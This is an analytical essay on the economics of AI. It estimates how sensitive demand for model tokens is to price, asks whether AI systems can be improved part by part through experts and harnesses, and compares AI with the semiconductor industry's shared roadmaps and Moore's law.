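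The estimate may also reflect developers' habits more than demand for AI. Buyers of an identical product should mostly choose the cheapest seller, so the elasticity between providers should be far above one. The low figure suggests that many developers rarely compare providers. On the other hand, OpenRouter automatically sends some requests to cheaper providers, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. The data also exclude closed models, which handled most of the tokens. The paper calls the estimate preliminary, and the abstract of the version that Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis later published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* omits it.

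OpenAI provided a larger test in 2026. From 27 July to 14 August, it offered a 50% discount through OpenRouter on two versions of GPT-5.6, the mid-range Terra and the small, cheap Luna. On 30 July it also cut their list prices. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's fell by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and that Terra's fell by 20%, to $2 and $12. Together, the two reductions made Luna 90% cheaper and Terra 60% cheaper for the rest of the promotion.

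OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the promotion with the weeks before it:

| Model | Price cut from 30 July | Growth in tokens | Growth in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90% | 13.8-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60% | 5.6-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.9 |
| Sol | None | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | – |

The last two columns follow from the first two and are approximate, since the discount was only 50% for the first three days.

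Much of the growth probably came from usage that would otherwise have gone to rivals. The two models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Other developers lost 5.3 percentage points and other OpenAI models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain in share came from outside OpenAI. But most rivals' token counts still rose a little during the promotion, so the shares can't be used to work out how many of the extra tokens were new demand. If all developers had cut their prices by 90%, Luna would have had few customers to win from them, and its sales would almost certainly have grown much less than 13.8-fold.

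The baseline is also unusual. All three models had launched on OpenRouter on 9 July, and use of a new model often grows in its first weeks at any price. Sol, the most capable version, is a helpful comparison because it launched on the same day but had no discount, and its use grew only 1.1-fold. But use of Terra and Luna kept growing even after the 50% discount ended and their prices doubled. Over the next six days, customers used 38% more of them per day than during the promotion. Something other than price was raising demand, and it may also have inflated the growth during the promotion.

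### Spending in 2026

Data on total spending can show whether customers' bills have grown, whatever the reason. Tunguz reports figures from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks business spending on AI. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports the figures OpenRouter has published for its own paid use. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) provides the figures for October to November.

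| Data | Period | Growth in quantity | Growth in spending | Naive elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | About 35 years | 300 million-fold | 60-fold | 1.3 |
| Ramp's business customers | January 2025 to November 2026 | 85-fold | 29-fold | 4.1 |
| OpenRouter | January to mid-November 2026 | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | 2.2 |
| Paid AI models | October to November 2026 | 1.79-fold | 1.08-fold | 1.2 |
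| OpenRouter | Latest four weeks to mid-November 2026 | 1.39-fold | 1.0-fold | 1.0 |

The naive elasticity is calculated as if falling prices caused all growth in use. The table's values are based on quantity and spending because Tunguz's price figures don't match the rest of his data. He reports that the average price on Ramp fell 54%, but a 29-fold increase in spending and an 85-fold increase in tokens imply a fall of 66%.

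A naive elasticity calculated from the November figures can be misleading. Token use rose 79% and the average price fell 39%, which implies that spending rose about 9%, close to the reported 8%. Dividing ln 1.79 by ln (1 / 0.61) gives an elasticity of 1.2. But suppose customers had continued all their October work at the same prices and added 79% more tokens on a model that cost a tenth as much per token. Spending would have risen 7.9% and the average price would have fallen 40%, almost the same as the November figures, even though no seller had changed a price.

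Much of the drop in the average price seems to have come from a shift in which models customers used. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the list prices of 374 paid models every day of the month. It found that 83% kept the same price throughout, and that sellers raised prices almost as often as they cut them (123 increases and 129 cuts). The count weights all models equally, regardless of popularity, so a few large cuts could still have mattered. But EconoTimes also reports more use of two cheap models, Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which suggests such a shift.

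The 79% figure is uncertain. EconoTimes published it on 26 November, before the month was over, and doesn't name the source. OpenRouter's growth of 39% in four weeks is much lower. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that total use on OpenRouter reached 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 8.2% more than the week before. As a rough check, four weeks at that pace would add 37%, close to the 39%.

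OpenRouter's elasticity measure fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth. A naive elasticity can be very high just because prices barely moved. If use grows 50% for unrelated reasons while the price falls by 7%, the calculation gives 5.6. Use and spending rose more closely together early in the year, so the 5.5 probably reflects new customers and new uses much more than sensitivity to price, and the later decline need not mean that demand collapsed.

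The slowdown in spending is harder to dismiss. EconoTimes reports that monthly growth fell from 40% in October to 8% in November, and OpenRouter's spending did not grow in its latest four weeks. But one month is weak evidence, and 8% a month would still multiply spending by 2.5 in a year. OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market, and its figures exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from developers. Ramp's card data miss many large contracts. Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

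Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, rising 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tunguz, who cites the company's filing for its stock market listing. Its net revenue retention was 900%, meaning existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Quarterly sales growth rose from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the cost per task in November 2025. Tunguz takes this as evidence of an elasticity well above one, but customers also had better models to buy, so the price cut doesn't explain all of the growth.

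AI meets the test for elastic demand over 2025 and 2026 as a whole, because customers' total spending rose many times over while prices fell. It would not meet the test on OpenRouter's latest four weeks of data alone.

### New uses and signs of saturation

The best reason to expect demand to keep growing is that a model can put far more tokens to good use on the same job. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, and reasoning adds more tokens. According to Dubach, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 218 million tokens on one set of benchmarks at maximum effort, at a cost of about $10 per task. At low effort, it wrote about a tenth as many tokens. If prices fell, a customer who can barely afford low effort today could use ten times as many tokens on the same tasks.

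Most companies have also barely begun to build AI into their work. In the German newsletter *KI ist anders*, asator quotes Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, who wrote in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that applications built on the models "remain in their infancy, except for a few industries". The long-run elasticity could therefore be much higher than any short-run estimate, because customers can't respond to a lower price by using software that doesn't exist yet.

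Cheap models already seem to create new demand. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of its predecessor fell almost exactly as much as use of the new model rose. When Google released the fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash that month, total token use on OpenRouter grew along with use of the model. These are only two releases, and other events may have affected use in the same weeks.

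Suppliers say demand far exceeds what they can supply. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that "the demand we already have for 2028 is striking". Suppliers benefit from saying this, but chip rents support the claim. Tunguz reports that rents at smaller cloud companies rose 48% in a year, and EconoTimes reports that the B200's rent rose 10.9% in November alone. Each token needs less and less computing, yet total demand for computing has outgrown a rapidly expanding supply. This is the closest AI has come to what Jevons saw in coal. However, AI developers use much of that computing for training and experiments, which they pay for partly with investors' money, so high rents don't prove that customers want to spend more.

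The strongest sign of saturation comes from the heaviest users. Ara Kharazian, the lead economist at Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most are also slowing their spending the fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of work. If other companies follow the same path, spending could level off while use continues to grow. But heavy users also have the most to gain from managing their costs, and they can save only once by moving each kind of routine work to a cheaper model. After that, their bills should grow again if they keep finding new work for AI.

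Most use also goes to models well below the best. Demirer and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on an index of test results. In December 2025, the best model scored over 0.7, but 90% of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming averaged 0.51, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. A better model adds little for simple work, so demand for better models can stop growing even while people want to use more AI.

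Most spending, however, still goes to the better models. Dubach cites a survey of large companies in which open-weight models handled 19% of tokens but received only 4% of spending, so customers paid about 5.6 times as much per token for closed models. Token counts understate how much frontier models contribute to developers' revenue, because a company may send millions of routine requests to a cheap model and still spend most of its budget on a few difficult tasks.

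Customers may have started responding differently to falling prices in 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token on OpenRouter was roughly constant in 2025, even though the price of a given level of intelligence fell steeply, because customers used the savings to buy better models. From January to mid-November 2026, the average price paid fell by 83%, so customers must have relied much more on cheap models. This could mean that cheap models have become good enough for most existing work, which would hold spending down for a long time. It could also mean that new uses such as agents need huge numbers of simple steps, in which case spending could grow as those uses spread.

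### How elastic demand has to be

An elasticity slightly above one was enough for chips because the cost of their factories grew slowly. The elasticity an industry needs to pay for its next generation out of sales is

1 + ln (yearly growth in the cost of the next generation) / ln (yearly fall in price)

with both expressed as multiples. For chips, costs grew 1.11-fold a year and prices fell 1.55-fold, so an elasticity of about 1.2 was enough. In AI, the cost of training the best model has grown about 3.5-fold a year and the price at fixed capability has fallen 5- to 10-fold, so the required elasticity is between 1.5 and 1.8. This is only a rough guide, since training is just one of a developer's costs and customers keep switching to better models.

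A naive elasticity is good enough here for judging the past, because a developer can pay its bills with new revenue whether or not lower prices caused it. OpenRouter's figure of 2.2 for most of 2026 is above the required range, but its figure of 1.2 for the fourth quarter is below it. If 1.2 were typical and prices kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year, customers' spending would grow about 40 to 60% a year. That would be several times faster than chip revenue grew, but far too slow to pay for training costs that more than triple each year.

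## Whether AI can be improved part by part

Sales may not keep up with the cost of ever larger training runs, so it matters how much developers can improve AI without training a whole new model. Computer makers rarely had to start over, because they could replace one part and keep the rest.

### Why separate parts speed up improvement

In *Does Technology Evolve?*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2009) argues that engineers combine existing building blocks into new technologies, a few of which become building blocks themselves. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he notes that the jet engine did not come from small changes to the piston engine. Arthur tested the idea with a simulation that repeatedly combined simple logic circuits. Arthur (2016) reports that the first full adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits and a carry, appeared after about 32,000 steps. Adders for two, three and four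 digits followed quickly. Basnet and Magee add that the simulation produced complex circuits only after producing ones of intermediate complexity.

Arthur's account explains where new technologies come from. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, explain how fast an existing one gets cheaper. In their model, each attempt at improvement has three steps:

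1. An engineer picks one part at random.
2. The engineer redesigns it, which gives random new costs to that part and to every part that depends on it.
3. If the total cost of these parts falls, the engineer keeps the new design. Otherwise the old one stays.

Suppose a part can cost anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and every part already costs 0.1. If a redesign affects only one part, one attempt in 10 succeeds. If it affects five, their new costs have to add up to less than 0.5, which happens once in 3,840 attempts. In the long run, cost falls with the number of attempts, t, as

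cost ∝ t^(−α), where α = 1 / (γ × d)

Here d is the number of parts that each redesign affects, including the redesigned part itself, and γ measures how hard it is to make a single part cheaper. With γ = 1, the two cases compare as follows:

| Parts affected by each redesign (d) | α | Cost left after doubling the attempts | Attempts needed for a tenfold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 times as many |
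| 5 | 0.2 | 87% | 100,000 times as many |

The number of parts does not change α, so a large technology can improve as fast as a small one if its parts are independent. When some parts are more entangled than others, the part that improves slowest eventually makes up most of the cost and holds back the rest.

In many industries, each doubling of total production cuts cost to about 80% of its previous level, so γ × d is about 3. In Moore's figures for transistors, cost falls to 58%, so γ × d is about 1.3. We would expect a value this low from a very modular technology (low d), but it would also fit one whose parts were unusually easy to improve (low γ), because cost data give only the product of γ and d. The model also represents improvement as blind trial and error on a fixed design, whereas engineers learn from past attempts and can redesign the connections between parts.

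### How computing separated its parts

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that differed greatly in speed and price but shared one instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor can carry out. Customers could move to a faster machine without rewriting their programs. Intel later did the same for personal computers by making new processors that could still run programs written for its 1978 chip, the 8086.

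Instruction sets separated software from chips, but chip designers still had to know in detail how the factory would make their chips. Around 1980, Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox published design rules that expressed every dimension on a chip as a multiple of one length, λ. A wire, for example, might have to be at least 2λ wide. When a factory learned to print finer lines, it could make the same design with a smaller λ.

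Companies could then specialise. TSMC opened in 1987 to manufacture other companies' designs, and firms such as Nvidia could sell chips without owning a factory. Designers could try new ideas without changing the manufacturing process, and manufacturers could improve the process without redesigning their customers' products. In the model's terms, both interfaces lowered d.

The separation had limits. Inside the factory, a new generation of chips still needed new lenses, materials and machines that worked together. The λ rules also became less useful as transistors shrank, and designers now have to adapt their layouts to each manufacturer's process.

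### Inside a trained network

A language model has no comparable internal interfaces. Training adjusts its parameters together, so each layer depends on the exact output of the layers before it, and changing one parameter can affect answers on many unrelated subjects.

Engineers ran into this problem long before today's language models. In 2015, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed it up in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first one's output. If someone later improves the first model, the corrections no longer fit, and the whole system can get worse.

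Developers have several ways to change part of a language model, each with its own limits:

- An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while the original ones stay frozen. One model can have many adapters, but an adapter generally works only with the model for which the developer trained it.
- Editing methods change a single fact by adjusting a few parameters. They often fail to update other answers that depend on that fact.
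- Distillation can pass skills to a model with a completely different structure, but it requires another training run.

Mixture-of-experts models are usually less modular than they look. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers normally train all the experts together, so the experts can't work separately. *FlexOlmo* (2025) instead trained experts independently on different datasets and combined them. *EMO* (2026) made all the tokens in a document share one pool of experts, so that groups of experts came to specialise in subjects. The full EMO model performed as well as an ordinary one, and small groups of its experts worked on their own.

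In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of replacing a part. They started with a finished model of 7 billion parameters and trained separate experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. They then joined the experts and trained only a small router to choose between them. The table compares average scores out of 100.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
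|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Separately trained experts | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining on all subjects | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |
| Averaging the parameters of separate models | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |

Replacing a model's older code expert, the part trained on code, with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than 2. A developer who retrains the whole model has to train it on every subject again to make the same upgrade. Training the experts separately also protected safety, which tends to deteriorate when developers later train a model on mathematics and code.

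Although the overall scores are nearly equal, full retraining did almost 10 points better in code. The experts also weren't fully independent. When Morrison and colleagues froze the parts that all experts share, the tool-use expert learned almost nothing, scoring 20.3 instead of 46.4. They had to let each expert change some shared parts and then average the results. Averaging whole models (the last row of the table) failed because the models had become too different. Most importantly, upgrading the original model means retraining every expert, as if each new processor required customers to rewrite all their software. The experiment is also tiny compared with frontier models, and nobody has shown that the method works as well at that scale.

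### The software around the model

Parts are much easier to recombine outside the network. A harness, also called a scaffold or agent framework, is the software that controls what input a model gets, which tools it can use and when it runs again. The tools can include search engines, databases and programs that run code, and developers can improve each one without changing the model.

Standard protocols make it easier to connect AI agents to tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. Without a common standard, connecting 10 agents to 100 tools could take 1,000 connectors, one for each pair. A shared protocol reduces that to 110, one for each agent and each tool.

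Models can also be interchangeable parts. OpenAI's *The builder's guide to GPT-5.6* (2026) suggests that a legal software company could use a cheap model to read handwritten memos and an expensive one to analyse them. The guide reports that the small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.0% for $1.33 on a test of finding obscure facts online, while GPT-5.5 had scored 84.4% for $33.27 three months earlier. Customers have even more choice with open-weight models, because they can switch hosting companies or add their own adapters.

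Several groups have measured the effect of changing only the harness. The first two rows below come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The next two rows come from *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), in which agents had to reproduce scientific results. The last comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which tested software engineering.

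| Model | Test | Weakest harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | Reproducing research | 51.3% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reproducing research | 82.1% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Software engineering | 96.0% | 97.7% |

The better harness also cut the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the games from about $41,000 to $19,000. Kimi K3's scores hardly differed between harnesses, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the most efficient one and 2.6 million in another.

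The ARC-AGI-3 gains are less modular than they look. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest parts of long games. The better harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material. OpenAI had trained its models to work with both features, so much of the gain came from restoring the conditions it had trained them for. ARC Prize still reports results from the standard harness because that harness gives every developer's model the same interface.

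Models and harnesses also have to suit each other. Nadgir and colleagues found that CORE-Agent, an open-source harness, was the best harness for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved all 39 tasks with it, and the worst for GPT-5.4, which solved 20. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a chart 56% of the time in CORE-Agent, compared with 1% in OpenAI's own harness. When agents abandoned the original code and used such images instead, they were right only about half the time. In McNerney and colleagues' terms, the model and the harness are not independent parts, because changing the harness affects how well the model works.

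The choice of harness doesn't always matter much. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding harnesses, each optimised for its developer's models, with METR's own general-purpose ones. It found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the difficulty of the task 32%. But those models already solved most of the tasks, which left little room for a harness to improve their results. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of 34 to 48 percentage points between two public harnesses running the same model.

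Some harness improvements carry over to other models, as they should if a harness is a real module. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), Lee, Nair and colleagues had a coding agent read the records of past attempts and rewrite the harness without changing the model. One resulting harness raised accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. *AutoSaddler* (2026) improved a harness for Claude Opus 4.6, which gained 9.0 points. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 5.6 points from the same harness without further tuning.

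### What a better harness adds

A harness may help a model solve new problems, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Elicitation or Expansion?* by giving models many attempts at each task. On a test of predicting criminal charges, a model with 20 billion parameters and an improved harness beat one with 120 billion parameters and a basic harness by 16 percentage points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per task, the larger model solved 60% of the tasks at least once and the smaller one solved 56%. About five sixths of the smaller model's improvement came from tasks it had sometimes solved before.

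A harness, the software around a model, can help the model answer questions it otherwise couldn't when it brings in new information. In one question about a film's producer, the basic harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found and reached the page 125 times. But on the hard questions in that test, no improved harness made the smaller model outperform the larger one. A better harness can therefore replace some of the benefit of a larger model, but it replaces the least on the hardest work.

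### Does end-to-end training make modules unnecessary?

The history of AI gives a reason to doubt that modularity matters much. Translation software once had separate components for matching phrases, reordering words and checking fluency. From about 2016, single neural networks trained on whole sentences replaced them. Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from such cases that, in the long run, general methods that use more computing beat methods that rely on human knowledge. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers a similar possibility for harnesses, that a sufficiently capable model might work out useful procedures for itself, so that those supplied by developers would add little.

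There is good evidence that models can learn to do what their harnesses did. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 end to end with features that harnesses used to provide, such as summarising long conversations and dividing work among several agents. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained models to imitate a smaller model working inside a harness, and large enough models matched and then exceeded the smaller model's performance with its harness. The difference in performance between harnesses may also be shrinking. On a test of fixing software bugs, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the harness, but only 73.2% to 77.6% for two later Claude Opus models. One harness of about 100 lines of code came within a point of the best. The comparison mixes two models and different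 sets of harnesses, but *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) also found that stronger models had less to gain from a harness.

Improving the model and the harness separately can make performance worse. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *JoMoHa* that training the two in turn made them less and less compatible and eventually hurt performance. Training both together gave better results than improving either alone.

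However, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* found that supplied procedures still made a difference with GPT-5.6 Sol. One small change to the agent raised average scores on two of three tests. As models take over old procedures, customers also give them longer tasks, which require new tools and new ways of managing information. Developers can easily try these in the harness before building them into a model.

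Absorbing a module also doesn't have to break the interface around it. Early personal computers used a separate chip for fast floating-point arithmetic. Intel built that function into its main processor in 1989, and existing programs kept running. Something similar happens when a better model takes over work from its harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in the same harness raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%, a gain customers could get by changing one part.

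Modularity therefore still matters, although the objection is right that individual modules around a model may not last. AI passes the test for modular design because a better tool, chip or model can replace the old one while most of the system stays in place. The interface is looser than in computing, though. An instruction set specifies what each command does, but a new model may respond differently to the same text, so customers have to test their systems again.

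Modularity helps the developers of frontier models much less than it helps their customers. New capabilities still come largely from new training runs, and a new base model makes the adapters and experts trained for the old one obsolete. Lee and colleagues could try about 60 harnesses in a typical search, but no developer can afford 60 full-size training runs to test 60 ideas. Developers instead rely on smaller experiments, which help only if the results hold at full scale.

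## Whether the AI industry shares a roadmap

Parts that engineers can replace separately still have to be ready at the same time. Suppose a new generation of chips needs ten new techniques from different companies, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on the planned date. The chance that all ten will be ready is only 11%. It rises to 74% if each has a 97% chance. A company that makes polishing machines would hesitate to spend years on a new model when the odds are 11%, because some other late part would probably delay its sales. It would have much better reason to invest at 74%.

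### How chip makers planned together

By 1983, Japanese companies held three quarters of the world market for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, according to Mollick (2006). American chip makers responded by founding Sematech, a research consortium that worked with the US government. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* describes how about 20 planners from Sematech's future members ran workshops from June 1987 to March 1988. The goal was to make American manufacturing competitive again sometime between 1990 and 1993. The planners picked future generations of chips, including one with lines 0.35 micrometres wide, and listed what nobody could yet do well enough to make them.

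| Task | What was missing in 1987–88 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing finer lines | Machines for 0.35 micrometres, with X-rays as one option | The industry kept using ultraviolet light, a choice it made only in 1994 |
| Stacking more layers of wiring | A way to flatten the insulation between layers | Sematech concentrated on chemical and mechanical polishing |
| Using larger wafers | Proven equipment for 200-millimetre wafers | Sematech demonstrated it at 0.35 micrometres by the end of 1993 |

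The chip-printing machines took so long to develop that the planners had to start choosing between methods about five years ahead. They also had to consider each method as a whole, because a new light source would need new masks and light-sensitive coatings.

In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas to extend this planning to the next 15 years. Gordon Moore chaired the meeting. Eleven working groups, each covering a field such as printing or wiring, set requirements for five future generations of chips. They also divided up the manufacturing cost, allotting 35% to printing and 25% to etching and layers of metal, so a supplier knew roughly what its machine could cost as well as what it had to do.

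The targets were consistent with Moore's law continuing. From 1992 to 2007, the capacity of a memory chip would rise from 16 million to 16 billion bits and its area from 132 to 1,000 square millimetres. The cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon would fall from $4.00 to $3.50. If every chip worked, the processing cost per bit would therefore fall about 150-fold, or 28% a year.

Spencer and Seidel report that the roadmap cost about $1 million a year to produce, in an industry with sales of more than $135 billion. The organizers published it free worldwide. It described what the industry would need and left companies to compete over how to provide it, so they could cooperate without giving away their best methods.

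Experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan later joined the Americans. IEEE, the engineering association that publishes today's roadmap, says they produced an international version from 1998 to 2015. Semiconductor Digest reports that in 2015 the organizers replaced its 17 working groups with seven teams, only one of which, More Moore, focused mainly on further shrinking. A successor with a wider scope, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, began in 2016. IEEE still publishes it, and *IRDS™ Roadmap* includes an update for 2025.

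### Did the forecast cause the trend?

Some scholars think Moore's law held because people expected it to. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, calls such trends self-fulfilling prophecies and gives the example of supercomputers, whose speed the industry expected to rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 therefore decided that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

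Van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993) describes a similar process in which promises turn into requirements, an idea he later developed with Arie Rip. Once customers expect four times as much memory in three years, a chip maker that plans for less can expect to lose them. Moore said that his law eventually "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

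The American roadmap is direct evidence for this view. When the planners updated it in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could continue for another 15 years. But the experts couldn't agree on how fast it would slow, so the planners assumed it wouldn't. Suppliers around the world then received targets based partly on that assumption.

The timing, however, shows that a roadmap wasn't necessary for most of the trend. Moore's law was more than 20 years old when Sematech held its first workshop. Moore told Mollick that when he revised his forecast in 1975, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." Mollick also points out that engineers and writers kept changing what the law measured, which made the record look smoother than it was. Moore's graph left out 1965 to 1968, when no product came close to the limit of what factories could make.

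Mollick attributes the steady pace of the early 1980s to competition instead. American companies tried to get ahead by making 64K memory chips with techniques meant for the next generation, 256K. They ran into delays, while Japanese companies improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Costs fell quickly as production grew, so latecomers had to sell at prices the leaders had already driven down. Companies could therefore lose money by moving either too slowly or too fast. This pressure didn't require anyone to believe in Moore's law, but planning also contributed to Japan's success. From 1976 to 1979, its government paid 40% of the cost of a joint research programme for five companies.

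Competition also made the industry faster than its own roadmap. The 1992 targets were based on a new generation every three years, with 100-nanometre lines due in 2007. Soft Machines dates the 90-nanometre process of Intel's Pentium 4 to 2002. Even counting from 2004, when the first of those chips went on sale, the industry was three years early. MacKenzie argues that a shared forecast also limits ambition, because designers see no reason to take on the cost and risk of beating it by much. In the 1990s the opposite seems to have happened, probably because each company knew when its rivals were likely to reach the next generation and wanted to get there first.

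The industry's expectation that the trend would continue could not sustain it once shrinking became hard. The roadmap's date for lines with a half-pitch of 8 nanometres (half the distance from one line to the next) slipped from 2028 to 2033 within a few editions. According to Soft Machines, the 2023 edition includes no further shrinking after the generation planned for 2031, only stacking. Density grew more slowly even though the industry still had a roadmap, experts who met every year and strong commercial reasons to continue.

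Some targets were missed for reasons other than physics. The 1992 roadmap listed wafers of up to 400 millimetres from 1998 onwards, but *Looking to the Future* notes that leading chips were still made from 300-millimetre wafers in 2016. MacKenzie accepts that the material world helps determine which prophecies come true. The evidence best supports the view that shared expectations help an industry make technically possible improvements on schedule, but can't make more improvements possible.

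### What coordinates the AI industry

AI has no equivalent of the 1992 roadmap, but four practices do part of the same job.

| Practice | Who coordinates with whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | A developer's researchers with those who approve its budget | Which abilities the next model will have |
| Nvidia's chip schedule | Nvidia with its suppliers and customers | Rival chip makers, and any joint decision about dates |
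| Supply and power contracts | One buyer with one seller | Companies too small to reserve capacity |
| Public benchmarks | Test makers with all developers | Dates, costs and methods |

Scaling laws let a developer estimate a large model's error from small models before paying to train it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Planning then works much as it did for the ETA10. If a developer wants five times as much training compute next year and chips deliver 1.49 times as much performance per dollar, it has to spend about 3.4 times as much.

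The first scaling studies were public, so investors, chip makers and rival developers could all forecast the same gains from more compute. This can make the forecast partly self-fulfilling. A developer that doubts the value of a larger model may still buy the chips because it expects its competitors to buy them. MacKenzie describes the same reasoning among factory owners who disliked mechanization but assumed other firms would mechanize. Such expectations can keep compute growing without changing how much each increase in compute reduces a model's error.

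A lower error is also a vague target because it doesn't specify which skills a model will have. Chip makers in 1992 knew that a memory chip with four times as many bits would store four times as much. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that some abilities remained hard to predict, even though the model's error was predictable. A software company therefore can't design a product for 2028 around a particular skill the way a computer maker could design one around a planned memory chip.

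Benchmarks partly fill this gap by setting public goals for particular skills. When a test such as ARC-AGI-3 appears, every developer can see what current models fail at and work on it. But unlike a roadmap, a benchmark doesn't set a date by which models should pass it or specify what suppliers should build. Each developer prepares separately, and can raise its score without making its model more useful elsewhere.

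Contracts provide much firmer dates than roadmaps. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers reached $540 billion in November 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). A memory maker can build a factory more confidently with a signed order than with only a roadmap. But the terms are usually private, so other companies can't plan around them. Large buyers can also reserve so much that others go short, as happened with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

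### A roadmap run by one company

Nvidia's published schedule comes closest to the old roadmap. It lists chip generations years ahead. In *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap*, Zuhair describes a slide on which Nvidia promises large gains every year, from Blackwell through Rubin to Feynman. Data-center builders and makers of memory, circuit boards and cooling equipment can plan for those dates. But Nvidia alone decides what is on the schedule, and the Rubin CPX, a specialised inference chip, had disappeared from it by the company's 2026 conference.

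A larger change followed in July 2026. Nvidia had planned to sell Rubin Ultra, its main chip for 2027, in a new server cabinet called Kyber. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the cabinet would arrive more than a year late. The main cause was a circuit board that manufacturers struggled to make. It covers almost a square metre, has 78 layers and replaces more than 20,000 cables.

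Nvidia also dropped an alternative plan to join two existing cabinets back to back after its largest customers objected to running them as one unit. Another alternative, optical links, would not be ready for full production until the Feynman generation. Nvidia had also cut the number of processor pieces in each Rubin Ultra package from four to two. Kyber was meant to connect 144 packages, while the existing cabinet connects 72. The largest group of closely linked chips available in 2027 would therefore have about a quarter of the processor pieces originally planned.

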